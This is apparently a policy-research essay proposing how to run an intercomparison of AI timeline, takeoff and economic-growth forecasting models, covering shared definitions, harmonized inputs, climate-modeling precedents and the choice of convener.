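Coding uplift needs an even more careful definition, because an uplift of 20 could mean that AI is as useful as having 20 times as many programmers or as making programmers work 20 times as fast. Extra programmers get in one another's way, and in the AI Futures Model it takes roughly 400 times as many to match a 20-fold increase in speed. Kwa's model at METR uses the labor formula 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of work automated, so 20 times as many programmers means 95 percent automation and 400 times as many means 99.75 percent. With a 1/v of 2.5 and effective compute growing 13-fold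 a year, the model reaches these two levels about three years apart.

Revenue is one of the few quantities that could appear in both a capability model and an economic one. The AI Futures Project counts only the revenue of the leading AI model developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia, and found that this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 index points. In 2025 the forecasters also made a cruder calculation, extending the leading AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion at its growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. It reached $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. They gave this result some weight but noted that nobody knows what revenue would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

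Every model should report wages as well as GDP. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with 18 percent growth, wages fall by about 85 percent, so a reader who saw only the growth rate would badly misjudge how most people fare. Few published forecasts allow this comparison. In Cunningham's table of fourteen forecasts, eight have no entry for labor's share of income, and thirteen have none for consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay.

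### Distributions, runs that never arrive, and blanks

It is better to ask models for the probability that a milestone arrives by the end of each year, and the probability that it never arrives, than for a single date, which hides long tails. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until at least 2085. An average of such dates means little, and the average is undefined if some runs never reach the milestone.

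A team that leaves out the runs that never reach the milestone will report a median date that is too early. Suppose 350 of its 1,000 runs reach the milestone by 2031, 500 by 2035 and 700 eventually. The median across all runs is 2035, but it becomes 2031 if the team drops the 300 that never reach the milestone.

"Never" has to be a separate answer from "not before the simulation ended" and from a blank, which means that the model can't produce the result. Kwa's model should have a blank for full automation of AI research. Its curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it, but this is a cautious simplification, and entering "never" would present it as a prediction. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105 percent because its developers think AI will eventually do every coding task. If Kwa's curve had the same ceiling, AI would reach full automation at the effective compute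 where it now reaches 95 percent, and "never" would become a date only a few years away.

Teams should also report their model's output separately from their adjustments to it. In 2025 Lifland's model gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and he raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automation in chip production and the wider economy. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead capped the length of takeoff in some simulations at two, five or ten years, for similar reasons. These adjustments may well improve the forecasts, but a convener who saw only the final numbers couldn't tell what the equations contributed.

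The protocol should require each team to share its individual runs, with every result for each run, as well as percentiles, because even complete distributions don't show how results are related. In 17 percent of Lifland's simulations, improvements in research taste alone could produce a very fast takeoff, with each doubling of AI's contribution to research taking less than about 70 percent as long as the last. Among the simulations in which AI automated coding in 2027, the figure was 35 percent. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link between early automation and fast takeoff is right, since a later takeoff would start with far more computing power. Other teams can examine the link only if they have the individual runs.

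### With or without a deliberate slowdown

Two teams can forecast the same milestone but answer different questions if only one allows for governments or companies slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project found this problem within its own team. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August 2026, the forecasters decided to assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible" in all their forecasts. Their older dates are therefore hard to compare with the new ones, even though the milestones have the same names.

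Kwa's condition is weaker, since it rules out only progress hitting a wall or being deliberately slowed. A company that can't get a loan for a data center isn't slowing AI deliberately, but it isn't going as fast as is technically feasible. GATE's default run shows how far apart the two conditions can be, because its planner invests far more in AI than companies actually do.

A conditional forecast is easier to interpret because the models contain equations for computing power and research but not for politics. Two teams with identical equations could report very different dates because one of them expects an international treaty. On the other hand, a pension fund or a finance ministry needs to know what is likely to happen, including any slowdown. Teams can get from one to the other if they state their assumptions:

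P(arrival by 2030) = P(arrival by 2030, no slowdown) × (1 − q) + P(arrival by 2030, slowdown) × q

Here q is the probability of a slowdown, and the other probabilities on the right are conditional on no slowdown and on a slowdown, respectively. In August, Halstead gave a 60 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 if there were no slowdown. If, for illustration, q is 30 percent and the chance of arrival by that date despite a slowdown is 20 percent, the overall probability is 48 percent.

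The required runs should therefore assume no deliberate slowdown, with a written definition of what counts as one. Each team could report q separately. The convener could then add a run with a specific policy, such as a limit on computing power. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional forecast because a government can use it to see how its decisions would change the outcome. The AI Futures Project has changed its model to simulate training runs explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing power.

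Growth models need the same rule, because regulation can slow the use of AI as well as its development. In the IMF's forecast for Europe, rules on occupations, safety and data privacy could cut the productivity gain by more than 30 percent. If a convener combined a capability forecast without a slowdown with an economic forecast that included one, the result would describe neither situation.

### Can GDP show what AI does?

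GDP is the natural economic result to ask for, since most growth models calculate output and governments publish GDP every quarter. But GDP leaves out consumer surplus, for which Cunningham includes a column, and some economists think it misses a great deal more. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Each year over the same period, a given amount of text at a fixed level of performance became 35 times cheaper, but answers became 2.2 times longer, so each dollar bought about 16 times as much. Combining the growth in spending with the gain per dollar, the output that AI systems produce for users grew about 39-fold a year.

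Very little of this appears in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) says that spending on AI computing is clearly part of GDP, but businesses buy much of that computing as an input to other products. Suppose a law firm starts paying an AI company $1 million a year and charges its clients the same total as before for the same services. The AI company adds $1 million to GDP and the law firm adds $1 million less, so total GDP doesn't change. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP" that treats AI as an economy trading with the human one. AI GDP grew by more than 2,500 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

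That figure is a poor substitute for GDP in an intercomparison. It relies on equal benchmark scores having equal economic value, which Korinek and McKelvey call uncertain. They offer it as a complement to the standard accounts, which they think still serve their main purpose. A vast increase in one kind of output can also be worth fairly little. In an example from *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, each doubling of a good halves the value of an additional unit, so its share of spending stays the same. If that share is one sixty-seventh and output of the good doubles every year, GDP grows by only 1.5 percent a year. That low growth rate is accurate in this example, because people value the extra output less and less.

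Free services are a stronger objection. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* cites economist Martin Feldstein's observation that telecommunications' share of GDP had hardly changed while smartphones transformed what people could do. Yet the last wave of digital technology did show up in the statistics. US productivity growth nearly doubled to 2.5 percent in the late 1990s, according to Gulf Times' *Measuring AI's economic impact*. Accounting rules are also changing, and Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 international standard for national accounts makes AI a distinct asset, though valuing it remains difficult. A protocol that requires GDP projections for 2035 should therefore specify which accounting standard to use.

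The best available estimate of what GDP misses is small. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumer surplus from generative AI at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. Counting the $67 billion increase, about 0.2 percent of US GDP, would have added roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth that year. That is negligible next to a forecast of 30 percent growth, but about three times the annual gain that Acemoglu expects from AI. GDP is therefore good enough for comparing GATE with Acemoglu. Acemoglu's and the OECD's forecasts differ by a few tenths of a point, so the convener should also ask for consumer surplus to compare them.

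## Which inputs should be the same for all, and which should be left to each team?

Once all the teams report the same quantities, any remaining differences in their results come from their inputs or their equations, and a single run cannot distinguish between the two. A convener therefore needs a series of runs, each giving the models one more thing in common.

| Run | What the teams share | What the differences show | What the run hides |
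|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Definitions of the results | How far apart the teams' forecasts are | Why they are apart |
| Common outside series | Paths for compute, spending and research staff | Disagreement about parameters and equations | Doubt about whether the chips, money and people will be available |
| Common parameters | Also the numbers that several models contain | Mostly disagreement about equations | Disagreement about the evidence for those numbers |
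| One mechanism off | Also the removal of one effect, such as AI speeding up AI research | How much each model depends on that effect | How the effect interacts with others |

### From best guesses to switched-off mechanisms

Best-guess runs come first because they give the convener something to compare the later runs with.

The run with common outside series is easy for Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model, because both take compute and research staff as inputs. Deciding what the series should measure is harder. Kwa assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which he describes in his note for METR as consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates. But according to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Both numbers can be right if they describe different things, such as a company's whole stock of chips and its largest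 training run. Over three years, though, 2.6-fold growth multiplies compute by 18 and 5-fold growth by 125. A team that used the wrong series would be off by a factor of seven, or about nine months of progress at the initial rate in Kwa's model.

Compute and spending also constrain each other. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. A protocol that fixes both series also fixes this rate of improvement, and will contradict any model that has its own equation for chip prices. The convener should fix one series and let such models calculate the other.

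Software efficiency shouldn't be a shared series, because it depends on compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If the convener lowered the compute path and kept the software path, the models would still get the fourfold gain without the large training runs that make it possible.

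The run with common parameters works best where one model contains another as a special case. Labor and compute produce research in the AI Futures Model roughly as

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight of labor, and ρ measures how easily compute makes up for a shortage of labor. The forecasters' median for ρ is −0.15, while Kwa's equation is the same as setting ρ to 0. The AI Futures team could therefore adopt Kwa's assumption by changing one number. Kwa reports that Lifland avoided 0 because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress.

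The choice matters little in practice. With a at 0.235, the middle of Kwa's range for labor's share, a hundredfold increase in compute with no extra labor raises R 34-fold if ρ is 0 and 25-fold if ρ is −0.15. Kwa expects the ratio of compute to labor to change by only 10 to 100 times in the period that matters, so the two teams could probably stop arguing about this difference in their equations.

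Shared parameters can also conflict with one another. In Kwa's model, an automated share of f implies an uplift of 1/(1 − f). Suppose a protocol set f at 0.375 and took an uplift of 4 from the survey of Anthropic's staff. These values are inconsistent, because an f of 0.375 implies an uplift of 1.6, and an uplift of 4 requires an f of 0.75. Teams choose their parameters as a set, so a convener who replaces some parameters has to let each team readjust the rest.

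Switching off a mechanism can reveal differences between models that don't show up in their forecast dates. In Kwa's model, automation speeds up research by leaving more human labor for each remaining task. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the model reaches 99 percent automation around the start of 2033. Holding that speedup at its January 2026 level delays the date by only about nine months, so the feedback shortens the wait by about a tenth. In Davidson's 2023 model, a broader feedback that also covers chips cut the time needed to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the two periods begin and end at different points, but it suggests that the models differ greatly in how much AI speeds up its own development.

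The protocol has to define what it means to turn "off" AI's contribution to progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI currently speeds up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Removing that contribution entirely would therefore cut the current pace by about 40 percent, and the run would start from a slower pace than today's. Freezing the contribution at today's level avoids this.

### Compute as an input and as a result

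The main technical obstacle is that some models calculate quantities that others take as inputs. Compute is an input in Kwa's model, but in *GATE* it results from a planner's investment, which economic growth funds. If the convener imposes a compute path, growth can no longer feed back into compute in *GATE*.

Overwriting the path would be simple to program, because GATE's three modules are separate enough to work with other models. But the chips would then cost nothing. The planner could spend the money saved on consumption or ordinary capital, which would make the economy richer for a reason unrelated to AI's capabilities. The convener could charge the planner for the chips, but then the planner would be making investments that are not optimal under the model's own equations.

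Adjusting one parameter until the model produces the shared path by itself keeps the accounts intact. If C(2030; θ) is the compute that GATE produces for 2030 when some parameter has the value θ, the team looks for the θ that satisfies

C(2030; θ) = shared value for 2030

It can do this by trial and error. One of GATE's optional add-ons already has a suitable parameter, which sets how far the private return on AI research falls short of the return to society. A larger shortfall reduces investment, but it may not reduce it enough. When Potlogea and Ho included this effect, the planner still spent far more than real investors do.

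Adjusting one parameter can make a model match the path at one date, but probably not at every date. The choice of parameter also affects the economic results. A team could lower GATE's compute by making chips more expensive or by making investors more doubtful. With expensive chips, the economy spends more on the same compute and has less left for everything else. Each team should therefore report which parameter it adjusted and by how much. If the required value is indefensible, the model's equations don't fit the path.

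Teams that run many simulations can instead keep only the paths that match the shared value, as Lifland and colleagues did with the speedup at Anthropic. Each remaining path is a complete run of the model, so its values are still consistent with each other. But few paths remain if the model made the shared value unlikely. Kokotajlo's settings would have left fewer than 40 out of every 1,000. Filtering also changes other quantities. The remaining paths usually had AI with better research taste in September 2026, which is one reason they reached the Superhuman AI Researcher so early.

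If the exercise compares only GATE and Kwa's model, the convener can avoid the problem by running GATE first and giving its compute path to Kwa's model. Kwa leaves out the effect of the wider economy on AI progress, so his model has no feedback loop that an outside compute path would break. The reverse would not work. GATE's default path would be a poor choice because its planner spends an enormous amount, so a run with more realistic investment would be better.

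### Two precedents from energy and climate research

Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum had to decide how much to standardize across models in its 37th study. *Policy implications of net-zero emissions*, by Bistline, Binsted and colleagues, compared 14 models of how the United States could reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions. Every model had to meet this target, but remaining emissions in 2050 ranged from 800 million to 3 billion tons.

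Models with a common target can therefore reach it by very different routes. The study can't show how much of the range comes from the models' equations, because the organizers didn't harmonize technology costs or fuel prices, though they encouraged modelers to match the US government's 2022 projections of fuel prices and demand where possible. Some results were still common to most models, including a fall of more than 80 percent in power plant emissions.

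AI modelers could copy how the organizers handled forests and soils. Models that didn't represent land use generally assumed that land absorbs a constant 800 million tons a year, while the others calculated the amount themselves. That default is large enough to balance all the emissions in the lowest result, while the highest would need another 2,200 million tons of removals. An AI protocol could likewise give Kwa's model a default compute path and let GATE calculate its own, as long as every team reported the path it used.

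Climate researchers harmonized more of the background assumptions with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five scenarios of how societies might develop up to 2100. Each pathway has a storyline and projections of population, education, urbanization and GDP. Having five pathways means that researchers don't have to rely on any single projection being right. In the original version, for example, world population in 2100 ranges from about 7 billion to almost 13 billion. Modeling teams use the projections to calculate energy use and emissions, and different models produce different emissions from the same pathway.

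Some of the energy models calculate GDP themselves, so giving them a shared GDP path raised the same difficulty as giving GATE a shared compute path. REMIND is one of these models. Its developers adjust labor productivity until a baseline run reproduces the pathway's GDP, then keep those productivity values and let GDP change when they add a climate policy. GATE's developers could do the same by matching the shared compute path in a reference run and letting compute respond in the others. Teams also need to be allowed to report that their model can't produce a scenario. No model could limit warming to about 2°C in the pathway of rivalry between regions, and researchers learned something about that world from the failures.

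The pathways' GDP projections leave out the damage from climate change, so a very hot scenario can include an economy unharmed by the heat. Climate modelers could accept this because the damage builds up over decades. A fixed GDP path would be a much bigger problem for AI, because automation in GATE can raise economic growth above 20 percent a year, and that growth pays for more chips.

### An illustrative two-by-two comparison

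A small example with illustrative numbers can show when equations matter more than inputs. It starts from the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November and combines two inputs with two equations.

The input is the length of the first doubling, either 3.6 months, the recent rate, or 7 months, METR's older estimate. The post *METR Time Horizons* described a scenario in which the trend returned to 7 months by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened, but a later return is possible. With steady doublings, the wait until the horizon reaches H hours is

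T = d × n, where n = log₂(H/27)

and d is the doubling time. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the wait is

T = d × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

The choice between these equations is disputed. Lifland and colleagues report that people strongly disagree about to what extent the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and that the disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

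The targets are 2,000 hours (one working year) and 250,000 hours (125 working years). Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need the longer horizon, although he meant a horizon at 80 percent success.

| First doubling takes | 2,000 hours, steady | 2,000 hours, accelerating | 250,000 hours, steady | 250,000 hours, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | 17 months | 47 months | 27 months |
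| 7 months | 43 months | 34 months | 92 months | 53 months |

Changing the input from 3.6 to 7 months always makes the wait 1.94 times as long. The effect of the equations grows with the length of the target horizon. The wait with steady doublings is 1.29 times as long as with accelerating ones for a horizon of 2,000 hours, and 1.76 times as long for 250,000 hours. Beyond about 1.5 million hours, or some 740 working years, the equations matter more than the input. The accelerating equation reaches an infinite horizon in 36 or 70 months, depending on the input, while steady doublings never reach it.

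For milestones a year or two away, a convener would learn most by checking the teams' inputs, but for superintelligence it would be better to focus mainly on their equations.

The example also shows that similar forecasts can hide a disagreement. Suppose one team expects steady doublings every 3.6 months, and another expects accelerating doublings that start at 7 months. Their best guesses for reaching 250,000 hours are 47 and 53 months, only 6 months apart. If both teams use an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, their forecasts are 20 months apart, and if both use 7 months, they are 40 months apart. Harmonizing an input can therefore make the forecasts diverge, so a convener shouldn't judge an exercise by whether the results get closer together.

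In this example, the wait is the product of d and a term that depends only on the equation, so their effects can be separated as ratios. The effects are harder to separate in real models. In the AI Futures Model, faster growth in compute also brings forward the date when AI starts speeding up research, so the effect of an input depends on the equations around it. Models also differ in what counts as an equation. The 10 percent acceleration is a structural assumption for somebody who extrapolates METR's trend, but the AI Futures Model has a parameter for it, so its team could try both versions by changing one number.

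### A trend that broke in February 2026

If a harmonized input is wrong, it is wrong for every team. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of a word), then averaging the results.

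GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent (e^(−0.99)) for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent (e^(−0.76)) for that model.

Most of that improvement came in a few months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. All the measurements use the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't seen in training.

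None of the timeline or growth models uses loss as an input, but several rely on a rate of software progress. A convener in January 2026 could reasonably have based that rate on a record like this one, since the old trend had lasted more than three years. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 takes 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Every team that used the old rate would have made the same mistake, however good its equations were.

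Replacing the old slope with the new one wouldn't solve the problem for long. A loss that fell by 0.156 a year from 0.76 would reach zero in just under five years, which is impossible because even a perfect model couldn't predict every token of new code with certainty.

The right replacement depends on why the trend broke. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used spare computing power. If so, the jump was a one-off and progress should slow again. If AI is doing more of the research, the fast pace may continue or increase. According to OpenAI's post, many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

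Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. The chart would help show whether more compute or better software caused the break, and so which input a convener should change. If AI itself caused the break, the speedup shouldn't be an input, because the takeoff models are meant to calculate it. A fixed rate of software progress would prevent them from doing so.

Some of the break may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and that the test set is small. He also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came mainly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,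 likewise says that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. By April, three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A convener who had instead followed OpenAI's loss through 2025 would have seen almost no progress.

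### How much to standardize

Standardizing more inputs is easiest to justify where teams differ by accident. Two teams may use different versions of the same dataset or define compute differently, and nobody learns anything from the resulting gap in their forecasts. The four electricity models nearly agreed once they had the same data and settings, which shows how much of this accidental disagreement a protocol can remove. Without common inputs, a team can also explain away any awkward comparison by pointing to its different assumptions.

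However, a team's inputs are often part of its theory. A team that expects a shortage of chips may have built its model around that shortage, and a shared compute path would remove the model's main contribution. Shared inputs can also make models agree more closely than they would with their own inputs. Each additional run also takes time. In the Energy Modeling Forum's study, the study received runs with the incentives of the Inflation Reduction Act, a major US climate law of 2022, for only 5 of the 14 models. The study's scenarios also did not include later changes, such as new projections of electricity demand from data centers.

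The best compromise is to standardize measurements and a few outside conditions, and to let each team model the disputed mechanisms in its own way.

| Input | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Current measurements, such as the time horizon or the largest training run | Same data for all, with a cutoff date |
| Compute or spending | Shared paths for models that take them as inputs; other models match a path by adjusting one reported parameter, and also run freely |
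| Research staff | Shared paths where the model has them |
| Economic growth without AI | Shared path where possible; *GATE* leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI |
| Difficulty of further software gains; how easily tasks substitute for one another | Each team's own values, with one extra run on common values |
| Software efficiency; share of work that AI can do | Each model's own calculation, where it has one |

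At least three compute paths would be better than one. Besides slow and fast growth, the convener should include a path that stays nearly flat for two years and then jumps, because a model that works well on smooth trends may behave very differently when a trend changes abruptly.

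## Who should convene the exercise, and why would modeling teams take part?

The convener has to choose the compute paths, and any choice will suit some models better than others. The convener also decides which teams to admit, which other scenarios they run and how to summarize the results. Each of these decisions can change the outcome even if every team runs its model honestly.

The growth forecasts in the first section show how much the median depends on which forecasts the convener admits. The five forecasts were 0.07, 0.15, 1.5, 18 and 30 percentage points a year, with a median of 1.5. If the convener also admitted the IMF's forecast for Europe (0.2) and the OECD's for the United States (0.25 to 0.6), the median would be the OECD's figure. If the convener then excluded the two highest because they come from theory and not from evidence about today's AI, the median would be 0.2. Each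 rule is defensible, but together they cut the median by a factor of more than seven. The choice of summary statistic matters too, since a median of 1.5 doesn't show that none of the five forecasts lies between 1.5 and 18.

Scenarios can favor a result through what they leave out. In *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) review criticisms of climate scenarios, including scenarios from their own community. They write that when a scenario doesn't specify conditions such as geopolitics or the capacity of institutions, models tend to default to minimizing cost. They also write that modelers often leave assumptions such as continuous GDP growth unchallenged, and that funding can strengthen assumptions about particular technologies, such as large-scale removal of greenhouse gases. An AI scenario that left out regulation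 and public resistance would likewise leave the planner in *GATE* free to invest whatever pays.

### Independent of the companies and of the models

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend permanent, independent testing of the influential forecasting models. Reviewers would rebuild the models, vary their main parameters, challenge their core assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens. They also recommend that other researchers build rival models with different structures, and that every model's assumptions be documented in one place. Currently, single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors.

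RAND's researchers also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They would spread the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships so that it doesn't depend on one host. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, as one warning. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

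The convener also needs to be independent of the models being compared. A convener with no ties to any AI company might still own one of the models, and could easily choose definitions that its own model handles well.

| Type of convener | Expertise | Main conflict of interest | Funding | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group with its own model (Epoch AI, AI Futures Project) | Compute, AI capabilities, model code | Would judge its own model | Mostly grants; OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Stronger with AI researchers |
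| Evaluator (METR) | Measuring what AI can do | Several models use its data, and Kwa's model comes from its staff | Large recent commitments | Stronger with AI researchers |
| Forecasting institute | Surveys, scoring forecasts | May favor human judgment over models | Mostly grants | Some with both |
| University or economics network | Growth theory, peer review | Members have their own models | Grants, often short | Stronger with economists |
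| AI company's institute | Economics, with company data nearby | Would forecast its own company's future | The company | Depends on trust in the company |
| International body (IMF, OECD) | Macroeconomics, policy | Has published its own forecasts; answers to governments | Member governments | Stronger with economists and officials |

METR has money and technical skill, but its independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked from a shared research center that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. These ties matter less for comparing equations than for judging whether a company is safe, but they would matter if the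 exercise relied on a company's account of how much AI speeds up its research.

An AI company's institute clearly fails RAND's test. Anthropic, for example, has an obvious interest in what people believe about AI's economic effects, so the Anthropic Institute should not convene the exercise. It should still take part, because it published the scenario model by Korinek and colleagues, which would be a useful entry in the comparison.

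In such a small field, a convener probably can't be completely separate from the modeling teams. Korinek, who heads the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia, co-wrote the forecast of 18 percent growth, the Anthropic Institute's scenario model and the model of explosive growth by Davidson and colleagues. Even the RAND study has links to its subject. Cotra and Kokotajlo gave feedback on it, and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting under the researchers' direction. RAND disclosed all of this, and a convener should disclose its own links.

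### The IMF's scenario exercise

The closest precedent for such a meeting took place at the IMF on December 10 and 11, 2025, with EconTAI as co-organizer. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a day of presentations followed by a day of scenario planning. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders split into six groups. Each group first discussed how a scenario would affect areas such as growth, jobs or financial stability if governments changed nothing, and then how governments would probably respond.

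The organizers developed two scenarios with the Windfall Trust. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, on timelines projected by the heads of leading AI companies. The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt AI. In one, regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slow adoption, and investors begin to doubt the companies' projections in 2027. In the other, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with few or no employees.

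Barhoumi and colleagues report that productivity gains could be substantial in both scenarios. This result follows largely from the design, because neither scenario had slow progress in AI capabilities. The design suited the IMF, which wanted to prepare for difficult futures. But in an intercomparison, it would hide one of the main disagreements, over when capable AI will arrive.

The participants brainstormed instead of running models. Each group worked on a particular scenario and set of topics, so the exercise didn't produce multiple answers to the same question. The meeting also followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. That encourages frank discussion, but readers of a model comparison need to know which model produced each result.

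Google DeepMind, the Federal Reserve, RAND and several universities took part in the IMF's scenario planning. The list of participants did not include Epoch AI, METR or the AI Futures Project. The IMF showed that it could bring economists, officials and an AI company together, but for a model intercomparison it would have to invite more of the people who build timeline and takeoff models.

### Dividing the convener's powers

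Every likely host has some conflict of interest, so dividing the work is safer than searching for a neutral body. Climate modelers' Scenario Compass Initiative, which maintains a database of scenarios, is one example. A steering committee coordinates it, an advisory board guides it, and six scientific working groups support both. One working group develops criteria for checking energy results, and another does the same for land use.

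For AI, a steering group of rival modelers could write the protocol. It should include people who work on timelines, takeoff and growth, and at least one modeler who expects AI to have modest effects. Rivals are good at noticing when a definition favors somebody else's model. But they might agree to leave out a run that would embarrass all of them, such as a test against past data, so a member without a model of their own should have the right to add runs.

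A separate analyst, also without a model, would collect the results and write the comparison. The teams could correct factual errors and publish replies, but they couldn't block publication. The analyst might be negotiating a job with one of the teams while judging its results, so the convener could require disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on both for outside researchers who assess its AI systems from inside the company.

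A university or a forecasting institute would be the best host for the analyst. Epoch AI and METR could supply data, and the IMF could sit on an advisory board as a future user of the results. Funding should come from several sources, so that no single funder can end the exercise after an unwelcome result.

Creating a new international organization would take too long. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest timelines, events would overtake most of the institutions they propose. The AI Futures forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An existing research center with a grant and two or three staff could start much sooner, and a larger body could take over if the first round proved useful.

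### Should any team be able to join?

Climate researchers have argued for years about which teams can join model comparisons. Many of their scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine energy, land use and the economy to project emissions. In *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*, Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) criticize comparisons of these models for not being open to every team. For the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, 937 of 1,336 scenarios came from such comparisons, so a team that couldn't join had far fewer ways to influence the assessment.

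Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum invited known teams through its network. The US government paid for some of them, and others could join if they covered their own costs. In projects with European Union funding, a team essentially had to belong to the project's consortium. Fujimori and colleagues list 23 major global comparisons since 1993. The 12 coordinated by the United States averaged 12 models each, while the 10 coordinated by the EU averaged 7. But the European approach has the advantage that teams take part in everything from designing the protocol to analyzing the results.

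Fujimori and colleagues propose a platform that anyone with a suitable model could join:

1. Researchers submit a short proposal to a central body, possibly the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which decides whether to endorse it.
2. A steering committee publishes the draft protocol, and outsiders comment on it.
3. Any team that meets the requirements runs the scenarios and submits its results to a shared database.
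4. Reviewers check the results against historical data, near-term feasibility and basic arithmetic.
5. The committee publishes a paper and releases the data.

The second step would be especially useful for AI. A team could discover early that its model can't produce a required result and ask for a change, and economists could object to a definition that only AI researchers find natural. But the platform would need more staff and money, especially for checking data. Fujimori and colleagues accept that research could become less efficient, and they recommend a gradual transition.

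IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* is already open to all modeling teams, provided that each scenario comes from a formal quantitative model and extends to at least 2040. In an AI exercise, the 2040 rule would exclude the scenario model by Korinek and colleagues, which stops in 2030, and the formal model rule would exclude forecasters who rely on judgment.

Open submission makes quality control harder, and the Scenario Compass Initiative handles this partly by labeling scenarios. Under IAMC's published criteria, a scenario can be consistent with historical data, inconsistent with it, or impossible to check because the team didn't report the variable. For carbon dioxide from energy and industry, IAMC allows a 20 percent deviation from historical values. For 2020, when the pandemic cut emissions, it uses that year's figure or a five-year average, whichever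 is more lenient.

AI modelers couldn't copy the 20 percent rule, because the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while global emissions change by only a few percent in most years. At that rate, 20 percent is about six weeks of growth, so a careful team with data two months old would fail. Setting the tolerance in months would be better. A six-month tolerance would accept errors up to a factor of 2.2.

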